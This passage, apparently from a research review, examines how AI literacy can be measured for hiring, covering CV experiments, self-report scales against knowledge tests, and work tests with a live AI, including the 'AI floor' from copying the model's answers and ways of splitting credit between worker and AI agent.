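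Surveys by consultancies and technology vendors are even weaker evidence. Hale (2026), in *'That is the wrong model for the AI era'*, an article on the technology site TechRadar, reported that employers now expect basic AI skills of all workers and that most would pay a premium for them. Employers can say this without raising anyone's salary. The firms that commission such surveys often sell AI tools or training, so they benefit when employers appear anxious about skills. They can choose whom to ask and which answers to publicise without publishing enough detail for others to check. Even without deliberate selection, the respondents may be a vendor's customers, who have already decided that AI matters.

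### Applying for real jobs with invented CVs

In a CV experiment, researchers write two fictional CVs that are identical except for the skill in question, randomly choose which one each employer receives, and count the replies. Motivation and schooling therefore cannot explain a difference in replies.

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, sent fictitious applications for 1,185 entry-level jobs in Britain, one per company, between March and November 2021. The jobs were in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. Each applicant had a master's degree in the field and a year's experience. Half of the CVs also listed an online course and mentioned AI skills, such as machine learning or IBM's Watson software, in several places. None of the vacancies specifically asked for AI skills.

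Over the next 40 days, 52 of the 594 applicants with AI skills (8.75%) received an interview invitation, compared with 43 of the 591 without (7.28%). The rates for any positive reply, such as a request to call back, were 16.2% and 13.4%. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

This doesn't prove that employers were indifferent to AI skills. The estimated advantage is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.6 to 4.6 points. At the upper end, AI skills would raise an applicant's chance of an interview from about 7% to 12%, a difference large enough to matter to a job-seeker. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of 4.2 points or more.

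AI skills seemed to help in two fields. In marketing, 16 of 100 applicants with AI skills received an invitation, compared with 7 of 100 without. In engineering, 10 of 100 did, compared with 4. But in IT, applicants with AI skills did worse, with 5 invitations per 100 compared with 10. Firpo and colleagues report significant gains for marketing and engineering. These may be real, but six fields and two ways of counting replies make 12 comparisons, and chance can easily make one or two look significant. It would also be odd for AI skills to help engineers but put off employers in IT.

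To check whether employers had missed the AI skills, which could explain the overall result, the researchers showed the same CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, and 95% correctly remembered which one mentioned AI. The participants also considered the skills relevant and expected applicants who had them to receive more invitations. Real employers responded less favourably than the participants predicted, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask recruiters what they would do.

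The experiment has limited relevance to AI literacy today. It predates ChatGPT, and the skills on the CVs were closer to a specialist's than to those of someone who drafts letters with an AI assistant.

### Asking recruiters to choose

Stephany and colleagues tested newer and more ordinary skills in August and September 2025. They recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose which candidate in each pair to invite. A CV might list AI skills, such as AI-powered scheduling for the office assistant or image generation for the designer. The researchers randomly varied whether the skill was missing, stated by the candidate, or backed by a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

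| | Firpo and colleagues | Stephany and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the experiment | 2021 | 2025 |
| Who responded | Employers with real vacancies | Survey participants with hiring experience |
| AI skills on the CV | Machine learning, IBM Watson, an online course | Mostly skills in using AI tools for the job |
| Outcome | An invitation to interview | A choice between two CVs |
| Rate without AI skills | 7.28% | 50% for evenly matched candidates |
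| Advantage from AI skills | 1.5 points, possibly due to chance | 8 to 15 points |

The difference between 1.5 points and 15 points four years later doesn't measure how much the value of AI skills rose. In a choice between two similar candidates, each starts with a 50% chance, and almost any relevant difference can decide the outcome. A real vacancy has many applicants and most get no invitation, so the same preference produces a much smaller change in percentage points. Survey participants also faced no consequences for a bad choice, and many probably guessed what the study was about after seeing AI skills appear in one pair after another. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the research. The assignment was still random, but the funding is another reason to repeat the study with real employers.

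The differences between jobs are more informative, because participants faced the same kind of choice for all three. Software engineers with AI skills were chosen in 60% to 72% of their pairs, and office assistants in about 55% to 60%. Graphic designers who only stated that they had AI skills were chosen in slightly more than half. In their explanations, 44% of participants choosing between designers were negative about AI skills, compared with 25% of those choosing between office assistants. Recruiters may wonder whether a designer who mentions an image generator made the work in their own portfolio.

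AI skills also made up for some disadvantages. An office assistant of about 60 without AI skills was chosen over a candidate of about 32 only 35% of the time. With an AI certificate from a company or a university, the older candidate was chosen about as often as the younger one. A university certificate in AI raised the chances of office assistants without a degree by up to 25 percentage points.

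For candidates without a disadvantage, a certificate barely improved on a plain statement that the person had AI skills. Stephany and colleagues report that a university certificate was clearly more effective than such a statement for office assistants with less education, but their estimates only weakly support this. The certificate multiplied the odds that a recruiter would choose the candidate by about 2.8 and the unsupported claim by about 2.5, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Certificates from LinkedIn and technology companies did worse than the unsupported claim.

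If recruiters reward a claim of AI skills that anyone can put on a CV, applicants without the skills have an incentive to make it too. Once most of them do, employers can't use the claim to identify skilled applicants, and its advantage should disappear. The 2025 result may therefore reflect an early stage, when mentioning AI still set a candidate apart.

Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly favoured candidates with AI skills much more strongly than recruiters who used it monthly or less. For software engineering roles, the regular users chose the AI-skilled candidate almost 75% of the time. Two applicants with the same ability could therefore fare differently depending on how often their recruiters use AI.

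Neither experiment recorded salaries. A firm that prefers AI-literate applicants may still offer everyone it hires the same wage, so the skill would affect who gets the job but not the pay. To measure the effect on pay, researchers would have to assign training at random and follow earnings. They would also need to know whether the trained workers had taken jobs that others would have got, because in the choice between two CVs, each invitation a candidate gained through AI skills was lost by the other candidate.

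## Can questionnaires and knowledge tests measure it?

The quickest ways to measure AI literacy are self-report scales, which ask people to rate their own ability, and knowledge tests, which have right and wrong answers. Neither needs a trained examiner, so an employer can give either one to thousands of people in an afternoon. But the two methods produce almost unrelated rankings, so the choice of method largely determines who appears to be AI literate.

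### How a self-report scale works

A self-report scale is a list of statements that people rate with a number. *MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presents the Meta AI Literacy Scale, which has 34 statements such as "I can operate AI applications." People rate themselves from 0 (the ability is absent or barely present) to 10 (it is almost perfect). Eighteen statements concern AI literacy itself and four concern creating AI. The other 12 cover psychological traits, such as confidence in solving problems with AI and control over frustration. One of these 12 is "I don't let AI influence me in my decisions." A 10 may not be the best answer, since someone who relies on AI sensibly will let it influence some decisions.

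Two other common scales are shorter. SNAIL, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy, has 31 statements on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. AILS, the AI Literacy Scale, has 12 statements on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. People rate each AILS statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 12 to 84. For three of the statements, agreement indicates lower literacy, so researchers reverse those ratings before adding them up.

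Researchers usually check a questionnaire by testing whether people answer its items consistently. Cronbach's alpha measures this consistency, normally from 0 to 1, and 0.7 is a common minimum. AILS reached 0.88 in *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*. But a high alpha doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because people who overrate themselves may do so on every item.

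Agreement between two self-report scales has the same weakness. In *Meta AI literacy scale*, Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) gave 149 adults, almost all in Britain, several questionnaires at once. AI literacy scores on MAILS correlated at 0.82 and 0.85 with the AILS scores for use and evaluation. If both questionnaires mostly measure confidence, their scores will agree even if that confidence is misplaced.

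### How a knowledge test works

*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of generative AI literacy for university students, with 20 multiple-choice questions and four options each. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on children's screen time, and the student must choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more details, compare the summary with the original paper, or get a second AI summary. The correct answer is to compare it with the original paper.

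Jin and colleagues tried 25 questions on 200 students and dropped five that did not separate strong students from weak ones well enough. The easiest of the remaining questions was about what generative AI does well, and 90% got it right. Only 27% chose the correct description of how a large language model writes, which is by predicting the next word. The researchers then gave the 20 questions to 355 other students to check that they worked as a single scale.

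In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) developed a test for adults in general, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). They collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, cut them to 107, and gave those to 514 German-speaking adults. The final test uses the 51 best questions. It covers understanding, applying, detecting and creating AI, along with ethics and generative AI, and typically takes about 22 minutes.

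To choose the questions, they modelled the chance that a person answers each one correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates people of different ability, and c is the chance that someone with very little ability gets it right. For an invented question of average difficulty (b = 0) with a = 1 and c = 0.25, someone of average ability has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, compared with 80% for someone one SD above average and 45% for someone one SD below. One answer therefore reveals little about a person's ability, so a test needs many questions.

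The same kind of model shows that GLAT is most precise for people about 0.8 SD below average, so it can identify students who need a basic course but is worse at telling a good candidate from an excellent one.

Guessing also inflates raw scores. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) corrected for this when scoring GLAT. The usual formula subtracts W/(C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of options per question. Someone who guesses on all 20 four-option questions will get about 5 right and 15 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 15/3 = 0.

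### From three tests to many

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 16 scales, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen were self-report scales and only three tested performance: one for university students, one for middle-school pupils and one for adults in general. Most of the 16 had passed checks of their internal structure. None had been checked for measurement error, which is how far a score is off for reasons unrelated to ability, or for whether translated versions were comparable.

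GLAT and AICOS are newer tests. Verí reports norms for AICOS-S, a 12-question short form of AICOS, from 2,131 German-speaking adults, which let an employer compare one person's score with a population. The median score is 8 out of 12, and the norms treat 4 as low and 11 as high. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* presents another short test. Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested 800 internet users in Israel with 26 questions, some of them about how far AI-generated information justifies belief. People who did better on those questions tended to trust generative AI less.

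Such tests go out of date quickly. One GLAT question asks whether a large language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately. It was written to test whether students know that a model's training data stops at a certain date. Many AI assistants can now search the web, so a person who uses one every day could reasonably give an answer that the test marks as wrong. Markus and colleagues expect some of their questions to become obsolete too, and recommend regular revision.

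### Self-ratings barely track test scores

Researchers can give the same people a self-report scale and a knowledge test and see whether the results agree. Verí combined three studies that did this. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a fourth study, gave both to 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan.

| Study | People | Self-report scale | Knowledge test | Correlation |
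|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 120 | MAILS | An older test for students | 0.21 |
| Markus and colleagues | 514 | MAILS, short form | AICOS | 0.04 |
| AICOS-S norming study | 2,131 | MAILS, short form | AICOS-S | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 288 | 13 statements | 18 questions | 0.07 to 0.24 |

Verí's combined estimate from the first three is 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so the true relationship in these samples could be zero or weakly positive but is very unlikely to be strong.

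The evidence is more limited than it might seem from the total of 2,765 participants. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of MAILS and tested German-speaking adults. The largest, which has 77% of the weight, reports a p-value of 0.11, but a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people should give about 0.02. The discrepancy is unexplained, though perhaps fewer than 2,131 people took both measures. Without that study the estimate rises to 0.107, but the interval then runs from −0.75 to 0.83, so the other two studies aren't enough to answer the question.

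For AICOS, noise in the two measures explains almost none of their poor agreement. A rough correction for noise is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This gives 0.04 / √(0.83 × 0.77), or 0.05, which is barely higher than the uncorrected 0.04.

A better explanation is that the questions in MAILS are mainly about what people can do, and those in AICOS about what they know. Someone may use a chatbot well without knowing how a model learns. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by building both of their measures around the same four areas: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. They wrote their test questions as classroom scenarios. In one, teachers had to choose which of four chatbot tasks suited a high "temperature", a setting that makes answers more varied.

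The correlations were still low, and they were hardly higher when the self-ratings and the questions covered the same topic. Teachers' ratings of their own AI ethics had a correlation of only 0.11 with their answers on practical and ethical use, but 0.23 with their answers on concepts. If people knew their own strengths, the first correlation should have been higher than the second.

Researchers in this programme have interpreted their weak correlations in two incompatible ways. Koch and colleagues predicted that MAILS would correlate highly with knowledge and treated 0.21 as support for the scale. Markus and colleagues wanted a correlation of at most 0.20 and treated 0.04 as evidence that AICOS measures something distinct. Both scales are meant to measure AI literacy, so if both did it well, their scores should agree.

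People who score well on one knowledge test tend to score well on others. AICOS scores had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on 12 questions that Markus and colleagues took from two older tests. That figure may be slightly inflated because AICOS borrows other questions from the same two tests, but it is still far higher than any correlation with self-ratings.

### What this means for a recruiter

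Suppose a recruiter asks 100 applicants to rate their AI skills and keeps the top 50. How many of them would also be in the top half on a knowledge test? If both scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance for each is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, we can write the test score as rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where X is the self-rating, Z is everything unrelated to it, and both are measured from their averages. If each applicant is a point with coordinates X and Z, the points spread evenly in all directions around the centre. The share of applicants who are above average on both the self-rating and the test therefore depends only on the angle of the wedge they occupy, which is π/2 + arcsin(r) out of a full circle of 2π. Half of applicants have above-average self-ratings, so dividing the share by one half gives the formula.

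| Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half on one measure is in the top half on the other |
|---|---|
| 0 (no relationship) | 50% |
| 0.055 (Verí's combined estimate) | 52% |
| 0.156 (top of the confidence interval) | 55% |
| 0.21 (highest of the three studies) | 57% |
| 0.58 (two knowledge tests) | 70% |

About 26 of the 50 applicants chosen by self-rating would be in the top half on the knowledge test, compared with 25 if the recruiter had chosen at random. Choosing only the 10% with the highest self-ratings wouldn't help much. Under the same model, they would average only 0.1 SD above the mean on the test. Applicants in the top 10% on a second knowledge test would average 1 SD above the mean on the first.

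These calculations probably overstate how accurate the questionnaire would be in hiring, because job applicants have something to gain by giving themselves a 9 and the volunteers in the studies did not.

Job applicants who take a knowledge test unsupervised can paste the questions into an AI assistant. Markus and colleagues asked participants to promise not to use aids and recorded when they left the browser tab, but neither step would catch an applicant who used an AI assistant on a phone.

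### Are AI users overconfident?

A weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores can arise when some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, so it doesn't mean that people generally overrate themselves. Zhang and colleagues sorted their teachers into six groups by the pattern of their results. One group of 43 had high self-ratings but lower test scores, and another group of 59 had low self-ratings but test scores near the average. The researchers judged the other four groups to be fairly accurate about themselves. The groupings compare each teacher with the rest of the sample, so a teacher in the first group stood higher on self-ratings than on the test but may not have expected a higher mark than the one they got.

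Teachers who had taken AI literacy courses or done similar learning weren't clearly better at judging their own AI literacy. Of the 186 with such experience, 75 were in a group with mildly inflated self-ratings, and no such group appeared among the 102 without it. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that earlier learning goes with more balanced self-assessment, partly because 30 of the inexperienced teachers rated themselves low and also scored low. But a low self-rating is accurate for someone with a low score. A little learning may raise confidence faster than knowledge, though the study can't establish this because teachers who sought out such learning may have been more confident to begin with.

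Other evidence points towards overconfidence in particular tasks. Lintner cites research in which people were confident that they could recognise deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) but couldn't. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Fernandes and colleagues (cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026), describes a disconnect between how well people perform with AI and how well they judge their own thinking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) gives a plausible mechanism. People normally check their work more carefully when they notice that a task is difficult. An instant, fluent answer from an AI removes that signal, especially for novices.

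In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a final test and, on average, underestimated them. The group without AI beat its predictions by an average of 0.93 points, and the four groups with AI beat theirs by 0.53 to 0.68 points. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Individual results varied widely, so many participants overestimated themselves.

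The participants were also fairly good at telling which of their answers were right. In the group without AI, a right answer had about a 75% chance of getting a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. In the group with AI and no further support, the figure was 70%. These figures leave out people whose answers were all right or all wrong. A person may judge their general AI skills poorly but judge an answer they have just given reasonably well. An interviewer might learn more by asking which parts of a piece of work the applicant is unsure about than by asking them to rate their AI skills out of ten.

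### What self-reports are good for

Verí argues that self-report scales remain useful for finding out what people believe about themselves. Suppose half the staff at a bank never open the AI assistant it has approved for them. A knowledge test might show that they understand the assistant well, while a questionnaire could show that they don't feel able to use it. An hour of practice with a colleague may then help them more than a lecture on how models work.

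Self-ratings do reflect people's experience of AI. In Koch and colleagues' sample of 120 people, they correlated at 0.49 with how often people used AI, more than twice their correlation with knowledge. In the mostly British sample, they correlated at 0.55 with a positive attitude to AI. A high score therefore suggests that someone likes AI and uses it often, which is useful when choosing who should try a new tool first.

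An employer can also use self-ratings and test scores together. Workers who rate themselves highly but score poorly may need a basic course but see no reason to take one. Those who score well despite low self-ratings may need only encouragement. Self-ratings are a poor way to judge whether a course worked, however, because a course can raise people's confidence without teaching them much.

Questions about specific habits may be more informative than questions about general ability. Lau and colleagues' Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which Verí reviews, has 13 statements on subjects such as whether people check an AI's answers. People with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. In *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers*, trainee teachers with higher scores on a 30-statement questionnaire also did better on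 a test of judgement in realistic scenarios. Both results are more encouraging than the near-zero correlations for MAILS.

### Do knowledge tests predict work done with AI?

Jin and colleagues tested this directly with 83 students from medical, healthcare and nursing courses. The students took GLAT, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and took a short test of how well they read charts. They next looked at charts showing how two nurses had divided their time in a simulated ward, wrote 100 words about the charts and answered six questions. They then repeated the task with new data and help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

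The researchers used all the earlier results together to predict the score with AI. Each figure below is the expected difference in that score, in standard deviations (SD), between students who are one SD apart on a single measure and equal on the others.

| Measure | Difference in the score with AI |
|---|---|
| Chart-reading test | 0.32 |
| GLAT | 0.22 |
| Score on the first task, without AI | 0.10 (could be chance) |
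| Self-rated skill with ChatGPT | −0.16 (could be chance) |

GLAT scores predicted how well students performed with AI, but self-ratings did not. If anything, students who thought they were good with ChatGPT did slightly worse. This is the best evidence that a knowledge test measures something useful, though the estimate for GLAT is imprecise (95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.43). Skill at reading charts appeared to matter at least as much, which fits the idea that people need to know the subject to use AI well.

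The experiment also leaves open what GLAT measures. Students who do well on it may just be better at multiple-choice questions, and the outcome included six such questions. Controlling for students' scores without AI should remove some of this effect, but those scores were such weak predictors that they may not have measured ability well. It would help to know whether GLAT predicts performance without AI equally well. If so, it would be measuring general ability more than AI literacy.

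People can also lose marks on a test for not knowing technical terms they don't need. Zhang and colleagues criticize GLAT on these grounds for its questions on tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. A teacher who has never heard of either may still plan good lessons with an AI assistant.

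AICOS has less evidence of this kind. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with a later quiz, but the quiz had five multiple-choice questions on computing. People with a degree averaged 31 points, compared with 27 for people without one. An employer who used the test to choose workers would therefore tend to favour graduates, even for work where nobody has shown that higher scores matter.

Markus and colleagues warn that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and recommend adding practical tasks. A student can earn a mark on GLAT by choosing, from four options, to compare a summary with the original paper. A worker has to think of that check without being given the options, and may have only ten minutes to compare the summary with a 40-page paper.

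## Can it be tested by letting people work with an AI?

A work test asks a candidate to do a realistic task with a live AI, so the employer can see the skill in use, which a knowledge test does not allow. Suppose a hotel chain asks applicants to answer a guest's complaint with an AI assistant. One applicant reads the booking record, sees that the guest has already received a refund, and tells the assistant so. Another pastes everything into the assistant and sends whatever comes back. If the assistant spots the refund by itself, both applicants send a good reply and get the same mark, which reflects the assistant's ability and doesn't show the hotel which applicant is more skilled.

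### How exams adapted to earlier tools

Examiners faced milder versions of this problem when they allowed books and calculators. Peh and colleagues review how they responded. In an open-book exam, a question about a fact tests only whether the candidate can find the page, so examiners ask candidates to apply facts instead. The SAT, an American college admissions test, has allowed calculators since 1994. In one study of a mathematics test, a calculator helped much more with some questions than with others. The national assessment of American schools therefore labels each mathematics question by the calculator's role in answering it.

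When a test requires candidates to deal with another person, examiners need that person to behave consistently. Medical schools train actors to present the same patient to every student. The OECD's 2015 PISA tests gave each pupil scripted computer partners for group problem-solving, so that nobody got an unusually helpful one. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), Globerson and colleagues go further by using one language model to steer a candidate's AI teammates to draw out the skills the examiners want to see.

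Peh and colleagues argue that neither approach is enough for a test of AI use. Unlike a book, an AI assistant can often write the answer, even when the question asks candidates to apply what they know. Scripting the assistant would remove its real mistakes, and handling those is part of the skill. They therefore give every candidate the same version of an unscripted model and try to show in advance that the model fails the task on its own.

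### The AI floor

The AI floor, c, is the chance that a candidate with no skill passes a task by using the AI's answer unchanged or almost unchanged. Let F be the chance that a candidate has the skill the task requires. A candidate who has it passes. One who lacks it falls back on the AI's answer and passes with probability c. So the chance of passing is

P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F

If 60 of 100 applicants have the skill and the floor is 0.5, those 60 pass, and so do 20 of the other 40. The formula has the same form as the one for guessing on a multiple-choice test. A guess among four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and at 1 the AI always gets the task right, so everyone passes.

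A floor makes each result less informative. Statisticians measure how precisely one result locates a person's ability with

I = (slope of P)² / [P(1 − P)]

where the slope is how fast the chance of passing rises with ability. A floor flattens the curve, so the slope of P is (1 − c) times the slope of F. Also, 1 − P = (1 − c)(1 − F). Substituting both and dividing by the information the task would give without a floor, F′² / [F(1 − F)], leaves

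share of information kept = (1 − c)F / P

A task's difficulty is the level of ability at which F = ½. At that level, P = (1 + c)/2, so the share kept is (1 − c)/(1 + c).

With a floor of c = 0.5, the slope halves, so its square falls to a quarter of its original value. P rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 to 0.1875, three quarters of its original value. Dividing a quarter by three quarters gives a third, so the task provides a third as much information, and an employer needs three such tasks to learn as much as from one without a floor.

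| AI floor | Chance of passing when F = ½ | Information kept | Tasks needed to match 100 with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 82% | 122 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 60% | 167 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 11% | 900 |

The task loses more information about weaker candidates. With the same floor of 0.5, someone with a 20% chance of having the skill passes 60% of the time, and the task gives only a sixth as much information about them as it would with no floor. A high floor is therefore worst for employers who mainly want to screen out careless applicants.

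The formula simplifies how people behave. Real candidates may correct half of the AI's mistakes, or have the skill and still fail on a bad day. Peh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a field study with real copiers, light editors and careful users to test how well the floors predict what people do.

### The Copy and Paste Test

Test designers normally estimate the chance of a lucky guess from real candidates' answers. They can estimate an AI floor, the score from copying and pasting alone, before any candidate sees the task. In the Copy and Paste Test, they give the task to the model, mark its reply as if a candidate had submitted it, and repeat this many times.

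A few failures by the AI don't establish that the floor is low. If the floor were 0.10, the model would fail n runs in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29. Ruling out a floor of 0.10 or more at the usual 95% confidence level therefore takes at least 29 runs without a pass. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is below 0.45, and ten that it is below 0.26. Showing that it is below 0.05 takes 59.

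Copying the reply to one prompt is the laziest strategy, but a candidate might also paste the task in pieces, pass on each new message as it arrives, or delete the phrases that make a text look machine-written. The floor is the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, so the designers have to test all the ones they can think of, and each extra test is another chance to be misled by luck. A standard correction divides the 5% error allowance among the strategies. With four strategies, each needs 42 clean runs instead of 29, or 168 in total for one task.

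Reading the materials closely and finding what the AI got wrong is the skill being tested, so it doesn't count as a shortcut. The designers also have to confirm that a careful person can get full marks. Otherwise, shortcuts could score low only because nobody can do the task.

### What the simulations found

Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test, the SIAA Standard, based on this method. In late October 2026 they ran about 700 simulations while writing 16 questions and a shorter starting test of ten tasks. An AI assistant marked the replies.

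Many familiar ways of making a task harder made no difference to the model. It pointed out two conflicting figures in all 10 runs and followed a rule in the materials in all 10. Given the source and a draft full of errors, it corrected every error. It could also follow hints meant for people. One task included two sentences that hinted at what the candidate should notice, and with them the model mostly left a decision to the person responsible for it. When the designers removed those sentences, the model recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 runs out of 10.

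Ten of the 16 questions seemed safe against simple copying when judged on the work alone. Only three held up in every condition against the strongest low-effort strategies, and another three held up only if the candidate pasted once and did not pass on later messages. A designer who simulated only the laziest candidate would have been wrong about most of the ten.

In November the team also tried out the marking rules. Of 155 copied answers to 12 questions, one reached the passing standard. This result pools questions that may differ. If the runs were spread evenly, each question had about 13, and even if all 13 failed, that would only show that the pass rate for copied answers to that question is below about 0.21. The answers were also plain copies, the weakest form of cheating. The designers had revised the questions against the same model until it failed them, so they expect their results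 to be optimistic. The evidence shows that a test can block the kinds of copying its designers thought of, but not yet that it ranks real people correctly.

New questions are screened less strictly than they should be in theory. The AI attempts each one alone five times, which is enough to catch a task it can easily do but not to confirm that its score without human help is low.

### Why a new model means a new test

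Many tasks have a low floor, meaning a low chance of passing by copying the model's answer, only because the current model tends to make a particular mistake, such as leaving in a detail that a careful person would cut. On one question, the model made its usual mistake in 9 of 10 runs. The designers then added six facts to fill gaps in the materials. This didn't change the work for a person, but the model's rate of making the mistake fell to 4 in 10. If that mistake was the only reason copied answers failed, the floor rose from 0.1 to 0.6, and the share of information the question keeps fell from 82% to 25%.

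A new model can change the floor at least as much, and designers can't know in which direction without checking. They therefore have to repeat the Copy and Paste Test on every question after each change of model and drop the questions that no longer pass. To compare scores between the old and new versions, they also need tasks common to both. Those tasks must not have become easier, and it may be hard to find many of them.

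*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used a similar screen to look for programming problems that neither a programmer nor an AI was likely to solve alone. It accepted a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions and every other leading model solved at most one of 10. The 45 participants, all students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot.

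| Who did the tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People with AI | 31.11% |

The floor was therefore close to zero, and the difference between the second and third rows is unlikely to be due to chance. But those figures are for models from July 2025. Luo and colleagues note that better agents may solve alone some tasks that currently need a person, and coding agents have improved enormously since then, so an employer who bought these tasks today would have to measure their floors again. Because each person did only two AI-assisted tasks, the study also measures the average benefit of working together much better than it measures which participants are better at it. Luo and colleagues urge extreme caution about using the benchmark in recruitment.

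Some tasks should last longer, with an important message arriving only after the candidate has pasted the materials into the AI. No model, however good, can account for that message in its first reply. Tasks can also require an action, such as stopping an automated process, that a candidate who only copies the AI's answers would never take. But candidates can still get around late messages by pasting each one into the AI.

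### What the AI cannot do for the candidate

Another way to find out what the person contributed is to ask them short questions about the work, without the AI, after they hand it in. Someone who sent the hotel guest an offer of a free night might have to say what dates it covers. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the candidate's reply, even if the reply was wrong, because the marker has already penalised that mistake. This scores the quality of the work separately from whether the candidate knows what they sent.

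The idea comes from programming courses, where about a third of students in one study struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code passed every test. Such questions don't depend on which model the test uses, but they may favour people who read and write quickly, and Peh and colleagues say the questions need a fairness study. A candidate might also copy the AI's work, read it carefully once and answer well.

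Marking has to discourage blanket suspicion too. A candidate who rewrites everything will catch all the AI's errors and spoil much that was right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, handles this by combining two rates:

d′ = z(errors corrected) − z(true statements wrongly changed)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the usual correction adds a half to each count and one to each total. Suppose an AI's draft contains four unsupported claims and ten true ones:

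| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| True statements wrongly changed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Corrected rates | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.05 |
| d′ | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A marker who counted only the errors caught would prefer applicant A, but by d′, applicant B is clearly better at telling true statements from false ones. The SIAA Standard is stricter than d′ because a candidate must meet separate requirements for catching errors and for leaving correct content alone to pass.

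The test also fails anyone who does the work well without using the AI, because their session provides no evidence of skill with AI. That is reasonable for a test of AI use, but it means the test can't give credit for correctly deciding that a task doesn't need AI, which several of the competency lists treat as part of the skill.

A work test also has to resemble the job. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier et al., 2025) studied a US Navy course for people who operate robots. A general AI literacy test showed no overall improvement after the training and did not broadly predict performance on practical tasks. Multiple-choice questions set in naval situations worked better. In one, trainees had to check an AI's predictions of landing-gear failures against engineers' maintenance reports, many of them vague, and say how the vagueness would affect the AI. Scores on these questions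 correlated with performance on several other tasks in the final competition, but the second group had only 13 trainees. The questions were also part of that competition, so people who were alert or motivated that day could have done well on everything. The questions did not involve a live AI either, so they tested trainees' judgement about AI without having them use it.

### Splitting the credit between person and AI

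An employer could also accept that the AI does much of the work and estimate each side's contribution statistically. For *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 American workers through the freelance platform Upwork for 386 sessions with AI agents. The tasks came from the workers' own fields and paid $20 each. Two AI judges scored every finished piece from 0 to 100. On a sample of 135 pieces, the AI scores correlated at 0.72 with scores based on human-written rubrics, after the researchers excluded three outliers.

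They modelled each score as

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + noise

The method comes from online games, where a player's rating has to be inferred from team results. The model attributes good results to the worker when that worker does well with several different agents, and to the agent when several workers do well with it.

After each session, the model compares the score with its prediction and divides the difference among the agent, the worker and noise according to the uncertainty in each. In an invented example, the model rates the agent at 70, with an SD of 1, and the worker at 5, with an SD of 2, and the noise also has an SD of 2. The predicted score is 75. The session scores 84, so the difference is 9 points.

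| | Uncertainty (SD²) | Share of the surprise | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 1/9, or 1 point | 70 | 71 |
| Worker | 4 | 4/9, or 4 points | 5 | 9 |
| Noise | 4 | 4/9, or 4 points | – | – |

The worker's estimate moves most because it was less certain than the agent's. Its SD has now fallen from 2 to about 1.5. The model now predicts 80 for the same pair.

A worker's rating is meaningful only in comparison with other workers' ratings, because adding ten points to every agent and subtracting ten from every worker would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The ratings are also less certain than the method implies. It gave the agent ranked first, Claude Cowork, a more than 99.9% chance of being better than the runner-up, Claude Code. But when Shao and colleagues repeatedly redrew the sessions at random and recalculated the ratings, Claude Cowork came first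 only 71% of the time. Workers' ratings rest on less data than agents' ratings, with about four sessions for the average worker and about 77 for each agent.

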